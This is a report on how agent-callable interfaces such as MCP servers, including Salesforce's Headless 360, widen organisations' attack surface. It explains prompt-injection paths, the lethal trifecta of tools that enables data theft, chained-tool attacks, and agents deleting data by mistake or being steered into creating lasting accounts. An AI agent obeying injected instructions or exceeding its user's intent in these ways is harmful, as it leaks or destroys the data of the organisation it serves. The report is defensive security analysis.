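# How agent-callable interfaces from vendors and internal systems widen an organisation's attack surface

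## What an agent-callable interface is and why each one adds risk

An agent-callable interface is any interface that lets an AI agent find and run operations in other software. An agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, often taking several steps without asking a person. Business software vendors now publish these interfaces for their products, and their customers build them for internal systems. An employee can then ask an agent to find an overdue invoice or close a support ticket, and the agent runs the operations itself.

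Each such interface also enlarges the organisation's attack surface, meaning the points where someone could make a system do what its owner does not want. Every tool an agent can call adds to both its capability and its exposure, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. How much exposure an interface adds depends on what its operations do, who may call them, and which tools the agent already has.

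### From an API to a tool

Most of these interfaces are built on an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request an action from another, such as reading a record or deleting a file. A programmer writes the code that makes the request and needs documentation to do so. Many vendors publish this documentation as an OpenAPI file, a machine-readable list of operations with the name and type of every input. For example, GitHub's file has an entry for searching the site's code repositories, with a required search text and optional inputs that sort the results.

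ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to April 2024, were an early case of a language model using such files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model used a plugin's OpenAPI description to build a web request, and how each plugin had to pass review before it entered the store. Connecting AI applications to services in general still took custom code for each pairing, up to M × N connectors for M applications and N services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, replaced those connectors with one message format. A vendor writes a single MCP server, a program or hosted service that offers tools to agents, and any application that follows the standard can use it. Unlike the plugin store, MCP does not require a server to pass review first.

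A tool is one operation that an agent can call, with a name, a plain-language description and a list of permitted inputs. In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025) compare GitHub's API entry for repository search with the matching tool on GitHub's own MCP server. The inputs and sorting options are nearly identical, and the tool's code only passes the request on to the API. The main addition is a sentence that explains to a model that the operation is for finding repositories by name, description or topic.

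Most official servers follow this pattern. Of the 116 that Mastouri and colleagues examined, 88.6% relied wholly or partly on the vendor's existing API, and 92% wrapped it without adding logic. The sample left out vendors with no public API, so the share across all servers is probably lower. Conversion also takes little human work. Automatic generation from OpenAPI files succeeded for 76% of the tools they sampled, and for 94.2% once software had repaired errors in the files.

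A tool usually has the same power as the API call underneath it, but a model chooses the call while the task is running. When a programmer writes the call into code, they choose it in advance and can test the code before anyone depends on it.

### One call from request to result

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs tools, uses a harmless weather lookup as its example. Three pieces of software take part, which *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) defines as the host, client and server. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool, and it works with the model. The client is a connector inside the host that exchanges messages with the server. The server offers the tools and runs them, either on the user's machine, with that user's access to files, or as a web service.

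Suppose someone asks the assistant about the weather in New York. The client requests the server's list of tools with a tools/list message. The server replies with one entry, for a tool named get_weather, which includes a one-line description and a schema (a formal list of inputs) with one required field for a city or zip code. The host gives the model this entry and the user's question. The model's output names the tool and fills the field with "New York". The client sends the tool name and input to the server in a tools/call message. The server runs its code and returns a short text, "72°F and partly cloudy", with a flag showing that no error occurred. The client passes the text to the model, which writes an answer or calls another tool.

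Earlier versions of MCP began with a handshake that set up a session. The current version, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July, has no handshake, and every request carries its own protocol version and client details. Those details include a name such as "my-app", but the client supplies this name itself, so it does not verify the caller's identity. For calls over the web, the tool's name is also sent in a header outside the message body. A gateway, a service between agents and tools that checks, limits and records each call, can therefore apply its rules without reading the body.

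The model chose get_weather by reading its description, so the user didn't have to name it. The MCP standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, so an application can follow the standard and still run every call without asking. The server's reply went into the same text as the user's question. This hardly matters when the reply is a temperature, but a tool that fetches web pages or support tickets puts strangers' writing there too.

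### Which operations an agent can reach

GitHub's API has over 600 operations and its MCP server offers 51 tools. For Slack the figures are over 200 and 8. Across the 42 servers for which Mastouri and colleagues could compare the two lists, the median server exposed 19% of the API's operations. The size of an API is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do through the vendor's server. The list of published tools is a better one, though it still leaves out the customer's settings and the agent's permissions. Five states are worth keeping apart:

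1. The operation exists: the software can perform it.
2. A vendor or an internal team has published it to agents, usually as a tool on an MCP server.
3. An administrator has enabled it for the organisation's agents.
4. The agent's credentials permit it.
5. The agent uses it.

An operation that meets the first four conditions is a reachable action, even if no agent has ever used it. Logs of past calls record only the operations agents have used, so they can miss reachable actions. For example, a company's agents may never have deleted a customer record even though half of them are able to, and an attacker who gains control of one of those could use it to delete records.

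The credentials are often OAuth tokens. OAuth is a standard that lets a person allow one program to act on their account in another without sharing a password. The person signs in and approves the request, and the program receives a token, a string of characters that it attaches to later calls. Scopes are labels on the token that limit which operations it permits, so one token might allow only reading records while another also allows editing them. Anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it. MCP has its own sequence for obtaining tokens, but an MCP server can also run without requiring any. Many agents work under a particular employee's account and permissions, which is called delegated identity. Such an agent can do anything the employee is permitted to do within the token's scopes, including using access the employee has forgotten about.

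MCP also lets a server show each caller only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. However, PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, training material from a web-security company, describes servers that hide a tool from some users but still run it if those users request it. The server therefore has to check the caller's permission when the tool is called.

An agent that can run commands or send arbitrary web requests can also bypass the published list of tools by reading an API's public documentation and writing the call itself. Enabling one such general-purpose tool therefore lets the agent attempt any call the documentation covers, and its credentials may be the only remaining limit.

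### Where the harm comes from

An attacker can cause harm through these interfaces by calling them directly or by steering the agent, and the agent can also cause harm by mistake.

An attacker can call an MCP server directly, without an agent, because the server accepts requests from any client that can send them, as PortSwigger's material stresses. It can also have all the flaws of any other web API. Zavodchik, Fogel and Atias add in *The Other Side of the MCP Threat Conversation* that the protocol makes an intruder's reconnaissance easier. With an ordinary API, an attacker may have to guess what an obscure address does, but an MCP server will list its operations on request, with their inputs and a plain-English description of each one's purpose. Developers also tend to loosen their input checks because models phrase things imprecisely, which lets more hostile input through to the databases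 behind the server. The three work for Akamai, which sells protection for such services, but their argument rests on how the protocol works. The defences are the familiar ones of requiring a login and checking on every call that the caller is allowed to perform that operation on that record.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model receives both as one run of text and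 predicts what comes next, so an instruction from the user and an instruction inside a document reach it in the same way. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this, and he advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, which involved a compiler (a program that translates code) at the computer-sharing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file, the compiler wrote over it, and the company lost its billing information. Hardy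 attributes the fault to the compiler having no way to tell the user's authority from its own. He also notes that the code was correct until somebody added the permission. Connecting a new server can create the same problem in an agent that has worked safely for months.

Hardy's solution was to give the program a separate, explicit permission for each file it had to write. David C doubts that language models, which he calls "inherently confusable", have an equally clean solution. He recommends fixed limits, set outside the model, on what the system can do.

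Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an injection can lead to data theft when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Such an agent can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the requested data and send it out. Willison particularly criticises MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, and a vendor who has secured one product can do nothing about the mixture. A single MCP server can also combine all three capabilities, as Atlassian's did according to Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*.

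Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. Meta's version is broader than Willison's because it covers injected instructions to delete data as well as to leak it.

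Reports disagree on how often injections succeed against current models. In a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent as it stood in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded, though Willison quoted the result with some reserve. By late August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) had relayed an outside researcher's report of an attack that works 80% of the time. Better models make a successful injection less likely, but the damage from one that succeeds still depends on which actions the agent can take.

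Agents also do harm without an attacker. An agent may try to fulfil an ordinary request in a way the person did not intend, perhaps by deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database. Injection filters do not help, because the request contains no injection. Meta states that its rule does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent that reads only trusted text can follow the rule and still delete the wrong table.

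Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs, applies to both the steered agent and the mistaken one. It also limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. It is difficult to apply because the permissions an agent needs change during a task. The Frontier Model Forum discusses granting each permission when a step requires it and revoking it straight afterwards, but notes that this fits badly with recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox.

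### An invented example: counting paths

In this invented example, an agent has two tools that read text outsiders can write, three that read private data, and two that send or change things. An attack path uses one tool from each group. The outsider's text comes in through the first, the agent collects private data through the second, and it sends or changes something through the third. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible paths. The company then connects a customer-records server, which adds one tool that reads outsiders' text, four that read private data, and three that send or change things.

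| Set-up | Read outsiders' text | Read private data | Send or change | Tools | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| With the whole new server | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 | 105 |
| With the new server, minus its writing tools | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 | 42 |

The number of tools has roughly doubled, but the number of paths has risen almost ninefold. Of the 93 new paths, only 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 use the new server's tools alone. The other 81 combine its tools with ones the agent already had, so a reviewer who examined only the new server would miss most of the new paths.

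The figure of 105 is an upper bound on paths of this kind, and many would fail in practice. The token may lack a scope that one of the tools needs, the email tool may reach only colleagues, a person may have to approve the last step, or the model may ignore the planted text. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how often such paths fail. The researchers sorted 12,230 published tools into nearly the same three groups. A first pass marked 5,666 as potentially risky, and testing confirmed 1,062, all but 19 of which could do only one of the three jobs. They then built ten chains of three tools each and tried every chain ten times. Nine chains worked at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded with 2025 models.

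The count also misses some routes to harm. An attacker who injects an order to delete records needs only a tool that reads the order and an action tool, meaning one that changes something outside the agent. The attack works without access to private data. An agent can also do harm by mistake if it has only an action tool.

The number of open paths still grows after these corrections. If permissions blocked 90% of paths both before and after the change, about one of the original 12 would remain open, compared with about ten of the 105. Permissions would have to become much stricter with each new server to keep the number of open paths steady. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, faced the same kind of growth when they scanned tens of thousands of published tools for dangerous combinations within single servers. The number of candidate pairs grows with the square of the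 number of tools, which makes far too many to check by hand. Their scanner reported 8,422 possible chains. The researchers tested 20 such reports from a sample of servers and confirmed 19. In all 19, the last tool did not produce the harmful effect when they ran it without the earlier steps, so a review of that tool alone could easily have approved it.

To apply least privilege, the invented company would first decide whether the agent needs to write to customer records at all. If staff only want answers about customers, leaving out the server's three writing tools cuts the number of paths to 3 × 7 × 2 = 42. Leaving out only its one tool for reading outsiders' text would cut the number to 2 × 7 × 5 = 70. Both totals are still above the original 12 because the four new tools for reading private data combine with everything the agent had before.

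## How the number and power of published tools have grown

The invented company increased its agent's tools from seven to fifteen. Across public MCP repositories, the number of tools rose about 36-fold, from roughly 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, measured this growth in *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), along with what the tools could do and which ones people installed. The study covers public tools, so a company using it to assess its own exposure has to allow for several gaps in the data.

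### What Stein counted

Stein searched GitHub, the main site where developers publish code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark). He added servers from Smithery, a public registry, and checked the result against two well-known lists of servers. These sources gave 73,338 candidates. He used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide from each project's README file (its introductory page) whether it was an MCP server, and to extract its tools. After he removed duplicates, unstarred projects and servers with no clearly described tools, 19,388 servers remained, with 177,436 tools.

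The count therefore depends on what developers wrote about their servers. The dates are also approximate, because Stein read each README once, in October 2025 or February 2026, and dated its tools by the month the server first appeared. A tool that a developer added in September to a server from January counts as a January tool, which inflates the early counts and understates the growth. Servers that their owners deleted before October 2025 are missing, which has the opposite effect.

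Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, the registries from which programmers install JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures. Those servers offered 42,498 tools, about 11 each, compared with about 9 across the full collection. Zha and colleagues report that most servers expose fewer than 10 tools.

### How Stein classified the tools

The first label describes a tool's direct impact, using categories from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perception tools read or fetch data, reasoning tools analyse it or plan with it, and action tools change something outside the agent. A single server often offers more than one type, such as read_file and edit_file.

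The second label, generality, describes where a tool operates. A narrow tool works in a constrained environment, such as one vendor's API. A general-purpose tool opens an unconstrained one, such as the whole web or everything on a computer. Stein assigned this label to each server, and all its tools inherited it. His examples show how the two labels combine:

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
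|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet | Audit any website for accessibility | Control a computer with mouse clicks |

Stein rated each tool's stakes using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The model placed each tool in one of 12 broad domains, then in one of 400 clusters, and then matched it to one of 18,796 tasks. Each task belongs to an occupation, and O\*NET has surveyed workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or money. On a scale of 0 to 100 based on those surveys, Stein classed scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and anything higher as high. Because the score is for the whole occupation, it can be wrong for a particular operation.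 For example, a tool that deletes a live database would probably count as systems administration, which is a medium-stakes job.

Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked the model's labels. Each classified 100 servers or tools without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with the model on 81% of direct-impact labels, 78% of task domains and 72% of generality labels.

The last figure is weaker than it looks because only about 21% of published servers were general-purpose. A person who labelled every server in a random sample as narrow would match the model about 79% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.7 for direct impact and 0.3 for generality, where 1 is perfect agreement, so Stein's results on action tools are more reliable than those on general-purpose tools.

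### What changed in sixteen months

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same work, gives a starting figure of 24%. The rise was steeper among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Tools for particular software products drove the growth at first, but later it came mostly from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved action tools.

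These are shares of what people installed. The mix of tools that developers published looks quite different:

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |
| General-purpose (any of the above) | 14% | 45% |

Half of the published tools only read data. A small number of popular servers account for most of the difference between the columns. The top thirteen servers received 79% of downloads on NPM and 43% on PyPI. Stein acknowledges that a few wrong labels among these servers could distort the results.

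Perception tools lost share, but their use still grew, because total downloads rose from about 80,000 a month to 14 million. They also matter for security, because Stein's scheme counts both reading planted text and reading private records as perception. Even a tool that only fetches web pages can leak data if an injected instruction makes the agent put a secret in the URL. A company that reviewed only its action tools would miss these risks.

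Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came next, with 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. Half of the PyPI downloads for which Stein had locations came from the United States, though PyPI's users are mostly Western.

The software share depends heavily on the categories and the sources. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of servers on 17 marketplaces, several of them Chinese. Of the tools they could classify, they put only 15% under software development. Their scheme has separate domains for infrastructure, data, the web and AI, while Stein's has one large domain for IT systems. The sevenfold difference in size between the two collections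 is a poor measure of growth since February, because Tang and colleagues searched more widely and read code, while Stein read documentation.

They also found that published tools overlap. They sorted 953,172 tools into 58,915 distinct capabilities, and 98.5% of the tools had at least one counterpart that did the same job. For example, eighteen separate tools send an email through Gmail. A company whose agent already has one of them gains no new power from the other seventeen, although each comes with its own code and maintainer. A count of tools can also understate what very broad tools can do. Amazon Web Services offers a single tool that covers some 15,000 operations, but it would add only one to Stein's total.

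AI coding agents now help build many of these servers. The share of new servers with signs of such help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein counted a server if its project credited a coding agent as co-author, contained a settings file for one, included changes submitted from an agent's account, or mentioned an agent by name. The figure therefore covers anything from light assistance to a server that an agent wrote entirely.

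Stein's method probably also misses a good deal of AI use. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector flagged 85 READMEs as AI-written, and Stein's method had found signs of AI in only 24 of those projects. The two methods measure different things, since a developer may use a chatbot for the documentation and write the code by hand. Stein did not test whether AI-built servers are less secure than others. They may increase exposure mainly by adding to the number of servers, because programmers' time no longer limits how many interfaces a company or a hobbyist can publish.

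### Payments and the UK financial authorities

Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations. Finance was the exception, with more action tools for high-stakes jobs than this pattern would suggest. In other high-stakes fields, the tools usually helped with the less consequential parts of the work. Medical tools, for instance, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

Stein examined payments more closely. The model graded each server on whether its tools could only show payment information, create a payment request, pay through a company such as Stripe, or pay directly, as with a cryptocurrency transfer. Human checkers agreed with 83% of these grades. The number of servers able to execute payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Published tools overall grew about 36-fold in the same period, so payment servers seem to have grown roughly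 in line with the market. Regulators still have reason to watch them, because many of the new servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken or fraudulent transfer may be impossible to reverse.

This analysis was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities. The Bank of England began working with the institute in 2025 to understand the risks AI agents might pose to financial stability. Public repositories can give a regulator early notice of new tools. For example, a server for Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, the official version followed in April, and Coinbase announced a wallet for agents on its website around the middle of the year.

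The method cannot identify which firms use a tool or how much money passes through it. Stein recommends it for early scanning, to help authorities decide whom to interview and what usage data to request. In a 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank of England reported that its Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. Stein also expects the method to become less useful over time. A browser tool can make a bank transfer or book a holiday, so counting browser tools provides little information about financial use, and agents that write their own tools as needed will leave nothing in a public repository.

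### From the public count to one organisation's risk

A security team cannot conclude from these results that its own exposure has grown 36-fold, or that 65% of what its agents do is now action.

Download counts don't measure how often a tool is called. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine may download the same server every time, while a company that keeps its own copy downloads it once and can use it thousands of times. Connectors that a vendor hosts, such as the ready-made ones in Claude, need no download. The figures therefore lean towards developers and towards tools they are trying out. Stein found some evidence of this on Smithery, whose usage figures include hosted servers. IT tools made up 80% of use there, compared with 90% of NPM and PyPI downloads. Anthropic has counted tool calls directly, and according to Cosmic, a software vendor that summarised the results,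 49.7% of them were for software engineering. Anthropic's customers are a different population, but this share is much lower than the 90% for downloads.

The 65% figure is also weak because Stein treated each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine action tools and one that reads, a single download counts as nine uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads. The method could also undercount the use of action tools on servers with mostly perception tools. Actions are not necessarily dangerous, either. They include editing a draft, and in Anthropic's data, again as relayed by Cosmic, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible.

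Public repositories also leave out the servers that companies build for their internal systems, as well as many that vendors host themselves. This makes the total too low, so Stein treats his results as a lower bound on the actions available to agents. The omission probably also skews the mix of tools. Payroll systems and customer records tend to sit behind private or hosted interfaces, so the tools that could do a typical company the most damage are the least represented in the public data. Stein suggests finding some of the missing servers by scanning the open internet for ones that respond.

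The largest overstatement of a single company's exposure comes from counting published tools as if the company had enabled them. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compiled 78,302 likely server projects and searched public code for projects configured to use them. They could match 5,975 configuration entries to a known server, which gave 5,138 distinct project-server pairs. Even if every pair involved a different server, more than 93% of the servers would have no known user in the data. The true share of servers without users is lower, because the method misses private configurations and the matching is imperfect. A configuration entry also shows only that someone set up the connection, not that an agent ever used it.

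A typical company's agents can reach far fewer tools than have been published, but the ones they can reach may well be more sensitive than the average published tool.

### What the applications connect to

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, July 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers, using a language model to classify how each one handles them. A manual check of 30 applications found the labels 96.5% accurate. About 69% of the applications were AI assistants for end users. Nearly 60% were not built for a particular field, and these were usually chatbots that users could connect to any servers they chose. The code of such an application reveals little about what its agent can reach, because that depends on each user's settings.

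The number of servers per application matters because most of the attack paths in the invented example combined tools from different servers. Majeed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 341 clients by Guo and colleagues, which found that 80.9% connected to a single server. Those clients cannot have cross-server paths, although a single server can still contain a complete path. Companies that connect an assistant to their email, documents and customer records at once are in the riskier minority.

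An organisation that wants to list its own connections has no standard place to look. About 85% of the applications kept their server list in a file, but only 30.7% of those used the most common filename, mcp.json. Others used a database or the browser's storage, and a few wrote the server's address directly into the code. By contrast, JavaScript projects declare the packages they depend on in a file always called package.json, so a scanner can find it automatically.

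The applications also differed in how much control they gave the user. An allowed list, which lets the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance, was available in 77.2% of them. Only 37.2% could pause for a person to approve a call before it ran. Another 20.0% had neither control, so the model could run any connected tool, and most of these applications only logged the call. The chat application NextChat works this way, while ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user must answer before the tool runs.

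These figures describe features in the code, and a user may have turned an approval step off. They also exclude commercial products, which may be stricter. According to Cosmic, 73% of tool calls in Anthropic's data appeared to have a person involved in some way, but a share of calls can't be compared directly with a share of applications.

An allowed list works well for narrow tools, because a company can decide once that its agents may search for tickets but may not send cryptocurrency. Stein points out that general-purpose tools are harder to govern this way, since allowing a browser tool lets an agent download malware as well as the files a user needs. He suggests that permissions for such tools should depend on the context of each call, and that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions such as large transfers. Tool downloads have shifted towards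 general-purpose action tools, for which an allowed list is least adequate. Nearly two-thirds of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied had no way to ask a person before the call.

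## How Salesforce opened its platform to agents

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which sales and support staff use to keep records of customers, deals and complaints. Since April 2026, customers on its Enterprise Edition and above have been able to connect this software to any AI agent that supports MCP. Many of the records are confidential, and some contain text written by outsiders, for example in a contact form. Salesforce's main safeguard is delegated identity, which gives the agent only the permissions of the employee it works for.

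### From pilot to Headless Toolkit

Salesforce began with a pilot in spring 2025. That October, it opened a public beta of its hosted MCP servers, which run on the company's own infrastructure (Salesforce, 2025). It launched a much wider programme, Headless 360, on 15 April 2026. "Headless" software works without its screens, and Salesforce said everything on its platform was now an API, an MCP tool or a command that a developer can type. Constellation Research's *Why Salesforce Headless 360 matters* predicted that other software vendors would copy the move. The hosted servers became generally available on 29 April (Belmont, 2026).

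In July, Salesforce's *Announcing the Headless 360 MCP Server Beta* (2026) introduced a single server that is eventually meant to cover the whole platform. Claudeforce, a partnership with Anthropic that puts Salesforce inside the Claude assistant, followed in late August. Until then, each user had to set up a connection. According to Nuñez (2026) in *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude*, an administrator connects the company once with the Claude plugin. The plugin went first to pilot customers, with an open beta planned for September.

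Salesforce has since renamed the programme Headless Toolkit. The renamed programme's documentation, *MCP Solutions for Headless Development*, still lists the Headless 360 server as a beta.

### What "every capability" covers

Salesforce has given varying descriptions of how much of its platform is open to agents. In April, it promised everything in a headline, but "the capabilities your agents need most" in the text below. In May, Winkelmeyer (2026) wrote of every major capability in *What Salesforce Headless 360 Means For Developers*. Salesforce has gone back to "every capability" on the product page for its *Headless Toolkit*.

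The broad claim depends on counting three routes together, which Winkelmeyer lists as more than 4,000 APIs, 220 typed commands and 60 MCP tools. A feature counts if any one of these routes reaches it. Most of the total are APIs that Salesforce already had, and the company's guide for administrators calls Headless 360 an umbrella term for existing and new features.

An agent that connects only through MCP can reach less. Salesforce has thousands of Connect APIs, which serve particular products, and Salesforce's *Products Supporting MCP* notes that customers can't yet turn every one into a tool. They can turn an automated process into a tool only if it shows no screen and doesn't run on a fixed schedule. Salesforce has also withheld some operations from agents. An agent can start a backup and inspect old ones, but a person must restore one through the ordinary interface.

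Some features had no API when Salesforce made its April claim. In July the company was still using an internal program, the Headless 360 Factory, to scan its administration settings for such features and generate the missing APIs.

### How an agent connects

Every hosted server is off until an administrator enables it. Salesforce's *Standard MCP Servers Reference* describes the ready-made servers, whose tools customers can't edit. Four of them handle ordinary records: `sobject-reads` only reads them, `sobject-mutations` creates and updates them, `sobject-deletes` deletes them, and `sobject-all` does all of these.

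An administrator can also build a custom server from selected standard tools and the company's own. Salesforce's *Custom MCP Servers* lists what a custom tool can run, including Flows (automated processes that staff build without code) and programs in Apex, Salesforce's programming language. A saved query can also become a tool that returns only the records and fields the administrator chose. Salesforce's tutorial *Create and Test Custom Server* shows how to build a sales server with one tool that creates a meeting task, one that calculates the health of a customer account, and two that search records.

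Next, the administrator registers the AI application, such as Claude or ChatGPT. Applications can't register themselves. The employee then signs in to Salesforce through a browser, and the application receives an OAuth token with a scope named mcp_api. During the beta, the token also needed the scope for Salesforce's general APIs, according to Salesforce's *Transition from Beta*. The mcp_api scope gives access to the MCP servers but not to the older REST APIs, so someone who steals a token with only that scope can't use it on those APIs.

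Each call then runs as the employee who signed in. Salesforce checks which types of record that person may use, which fields they may see or edit, and which individual records colleagues have shared with them. Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* rules out shared service accounts and sign-ins by unattended software, so every call can be traced to a named person.

The user doesn't have to be present when the agent acts. The token lasts a year by default, according to Salesforce's (2026) guide to securing the servers. Any user in the company can connect through a registered application unless an administrator restricts access. The guide recommends a shorter token life in production and shows how to limit access to approved users.

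### Salesforce's case for the design

Belmont, a product director at Salesforce, calls MCP a safety mechanism. A program with ordinary API access can try any request its credentials allow, and the old scope allowed a great deal. An MCP server offers a list of named operations with defined inputs, and an agent can call only what is on the list. The same agent can therefore do less with an mcp_api token than with a general one.

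Winkelmeyer explains that the company's own validation rules, which reject unacceptable data, and its approval chains also apply to agents. A large discount that needs a manager's approval still needs it when an agent enters the discount. A company that built its own connector around the REST APIs could easily lose some of these controls. Salesforce's *Best Practices* warns that such a connector bypasses security controls and removes the record of individual requests.

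Salesforce can also argue that little of this is new. It reminds administrators that it has had APIs since 2000, and developers have long built websites and mobile apps that use its data without its screens. If agent interfaces are only old APIs under a new name, a company that already has 4,000 APIs should gain little exposure from 60 tools. Mastouri and colleagues found that most official MCP servers simply wrap an existing API, which supports this view.

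### Whether the tool list is a real limit

Belmont's claim holds for the read-only server. Salesforce's *SObject Reads* lists six tools, which look up the structure of the data, query and search records, follow links between records, and identify the user and their recent work. None of these tools changes anything, and an injected instruction cannot add a tool that does.

Salesforce's *Headless 360 MCP Server (Beta)* describes the server's four tools. Discover searches a library of operations for ones that fit the request, and Describe returns the instructions for one of them. Dispatch carries out the operation, and the fourth tool is a read-only version of Dispatch. Dispatch takes a web address and an HTTP method, which can be DELETE. Salesforce checks the user's access before it runs the operation.

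Salesforce chose this design because a model would waste time and money reading thousands of tool descriptions. But it also means an administrator who enables the server approves a library that will keep growing. The beta opened with about 100 skills (packaged instructions for a task), and Salesforce is preparing thousands more. The first ones already let an agent create users, assign permissions and deploy Apex code that runs whenever a record changes. An attacker who steered an administrator's agent could use these skills to create an account that still works after the session ends.

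Controls based on tool names are also weak here. If an administrator tells an assistant to stop asking before it uses Dispatch, because it uses the tool all day to log phone calls, it will also not ask before using Dispatch to deactivate a colleague's account. To distinguish the two actions, a control has to check the address and method inside each request. Standard and custom servers have a more stable list of tools, although Salesforce's *Hosted MCP Servers End-of-Life* warns that those tools may also change between releases.

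Belmont's guarantee also covers only the MCP route. A Salesforce executive told VentureBeat that he was "not at all sure" MCP would remain the standard, which is why the company often offers an API and typed commands as well. Any agent that can run commands, such as a coding agent with a developer's command-line login, may bypass the published tools.

### How much is new

The tools for ordinary records are largely old APIs under new names. The query tool accepts SOQL, the query language that Salesforce programmers already used. The Headless 360 Factory, however, creates APIs for existing settings operations that programs previously had no supported way to call.

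Agents also bypass the limits that the screen places on users. Winkelmeyer acknowledges that companies have relied partly on those limits and now have to enforce all their rules in the data layer underneath. For instance, a company might have left a field off the sales team's page without removing the team's permission to edit it. The salespeople never see the field, but their agents can change it, so it is true that "existing permissions still apply", but they don't protect the field.

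More people can also now direct software at these APIs. Patrick Stokes, Salesforce's president of applications and marketing, told Nuñez that the average office worker doesn't deal with MCP servers, and that the Claude plugin removes the need to. He estimated that reviewing a seller's open deals takes about 10,000 clicks in Salesforce, while Claude does it in about 30 seconds. An agent that has misunderstood its task or is following an attacker's instruction works just as fast, and one transaction can read up to 50,000 records. Keenan (2026), in *Rohan Kumar Interview*, warns that headless access lets agents exploit badly configured permissions "at machine speed". As a paid adviser to Salesforce, he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

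### What inherited permissions leave open

Inherited permissions limit an agent to its user's access, but they don't ensure that the user wanted a particular action. If a salesperson may edit 400 customer records, an injected instruction to edit all 400 passes every permission check. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, except that the misused authority belongs to the employee rather than the compiler.

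The risk grows with the access people hold but don't use. For example, someone who moved to sales may still have the right to edit support cases. Nuñez summed up the appeal to buyers as "nothing to re-audit", but Salesforce's guide for administrators recommends reviewing permissions as a company opens its platform to agents.

The OAuth scope does little to narrow this access, because mcp_api grants access to hosted MCP servers in general and doesn't distinguish reading from writing. According to Salesforce's security guide, an administrator also can't use an application's registration to restrict it to one server. Suppose a company enables sobject-all for its data team and sobject-reads for sales. A salesperson who is allowed to sign in through the same application could apparently connect to sobject-all too, with whatever editing rights they hold. The company would have to prevent this in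 the AI application's settings or by reducing the salesperson's permissions.

AWS lets a company set separate permissions for an agent and the person it works for. Salesforce's *Headless Toolkit* page seems to describe something similar, with "its own distinct, auditable identity" for every agent. But according to the technical documentation, calls to Salesforce's hosted servers run as the user, and a company should plan on that basis.

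### What the logs record

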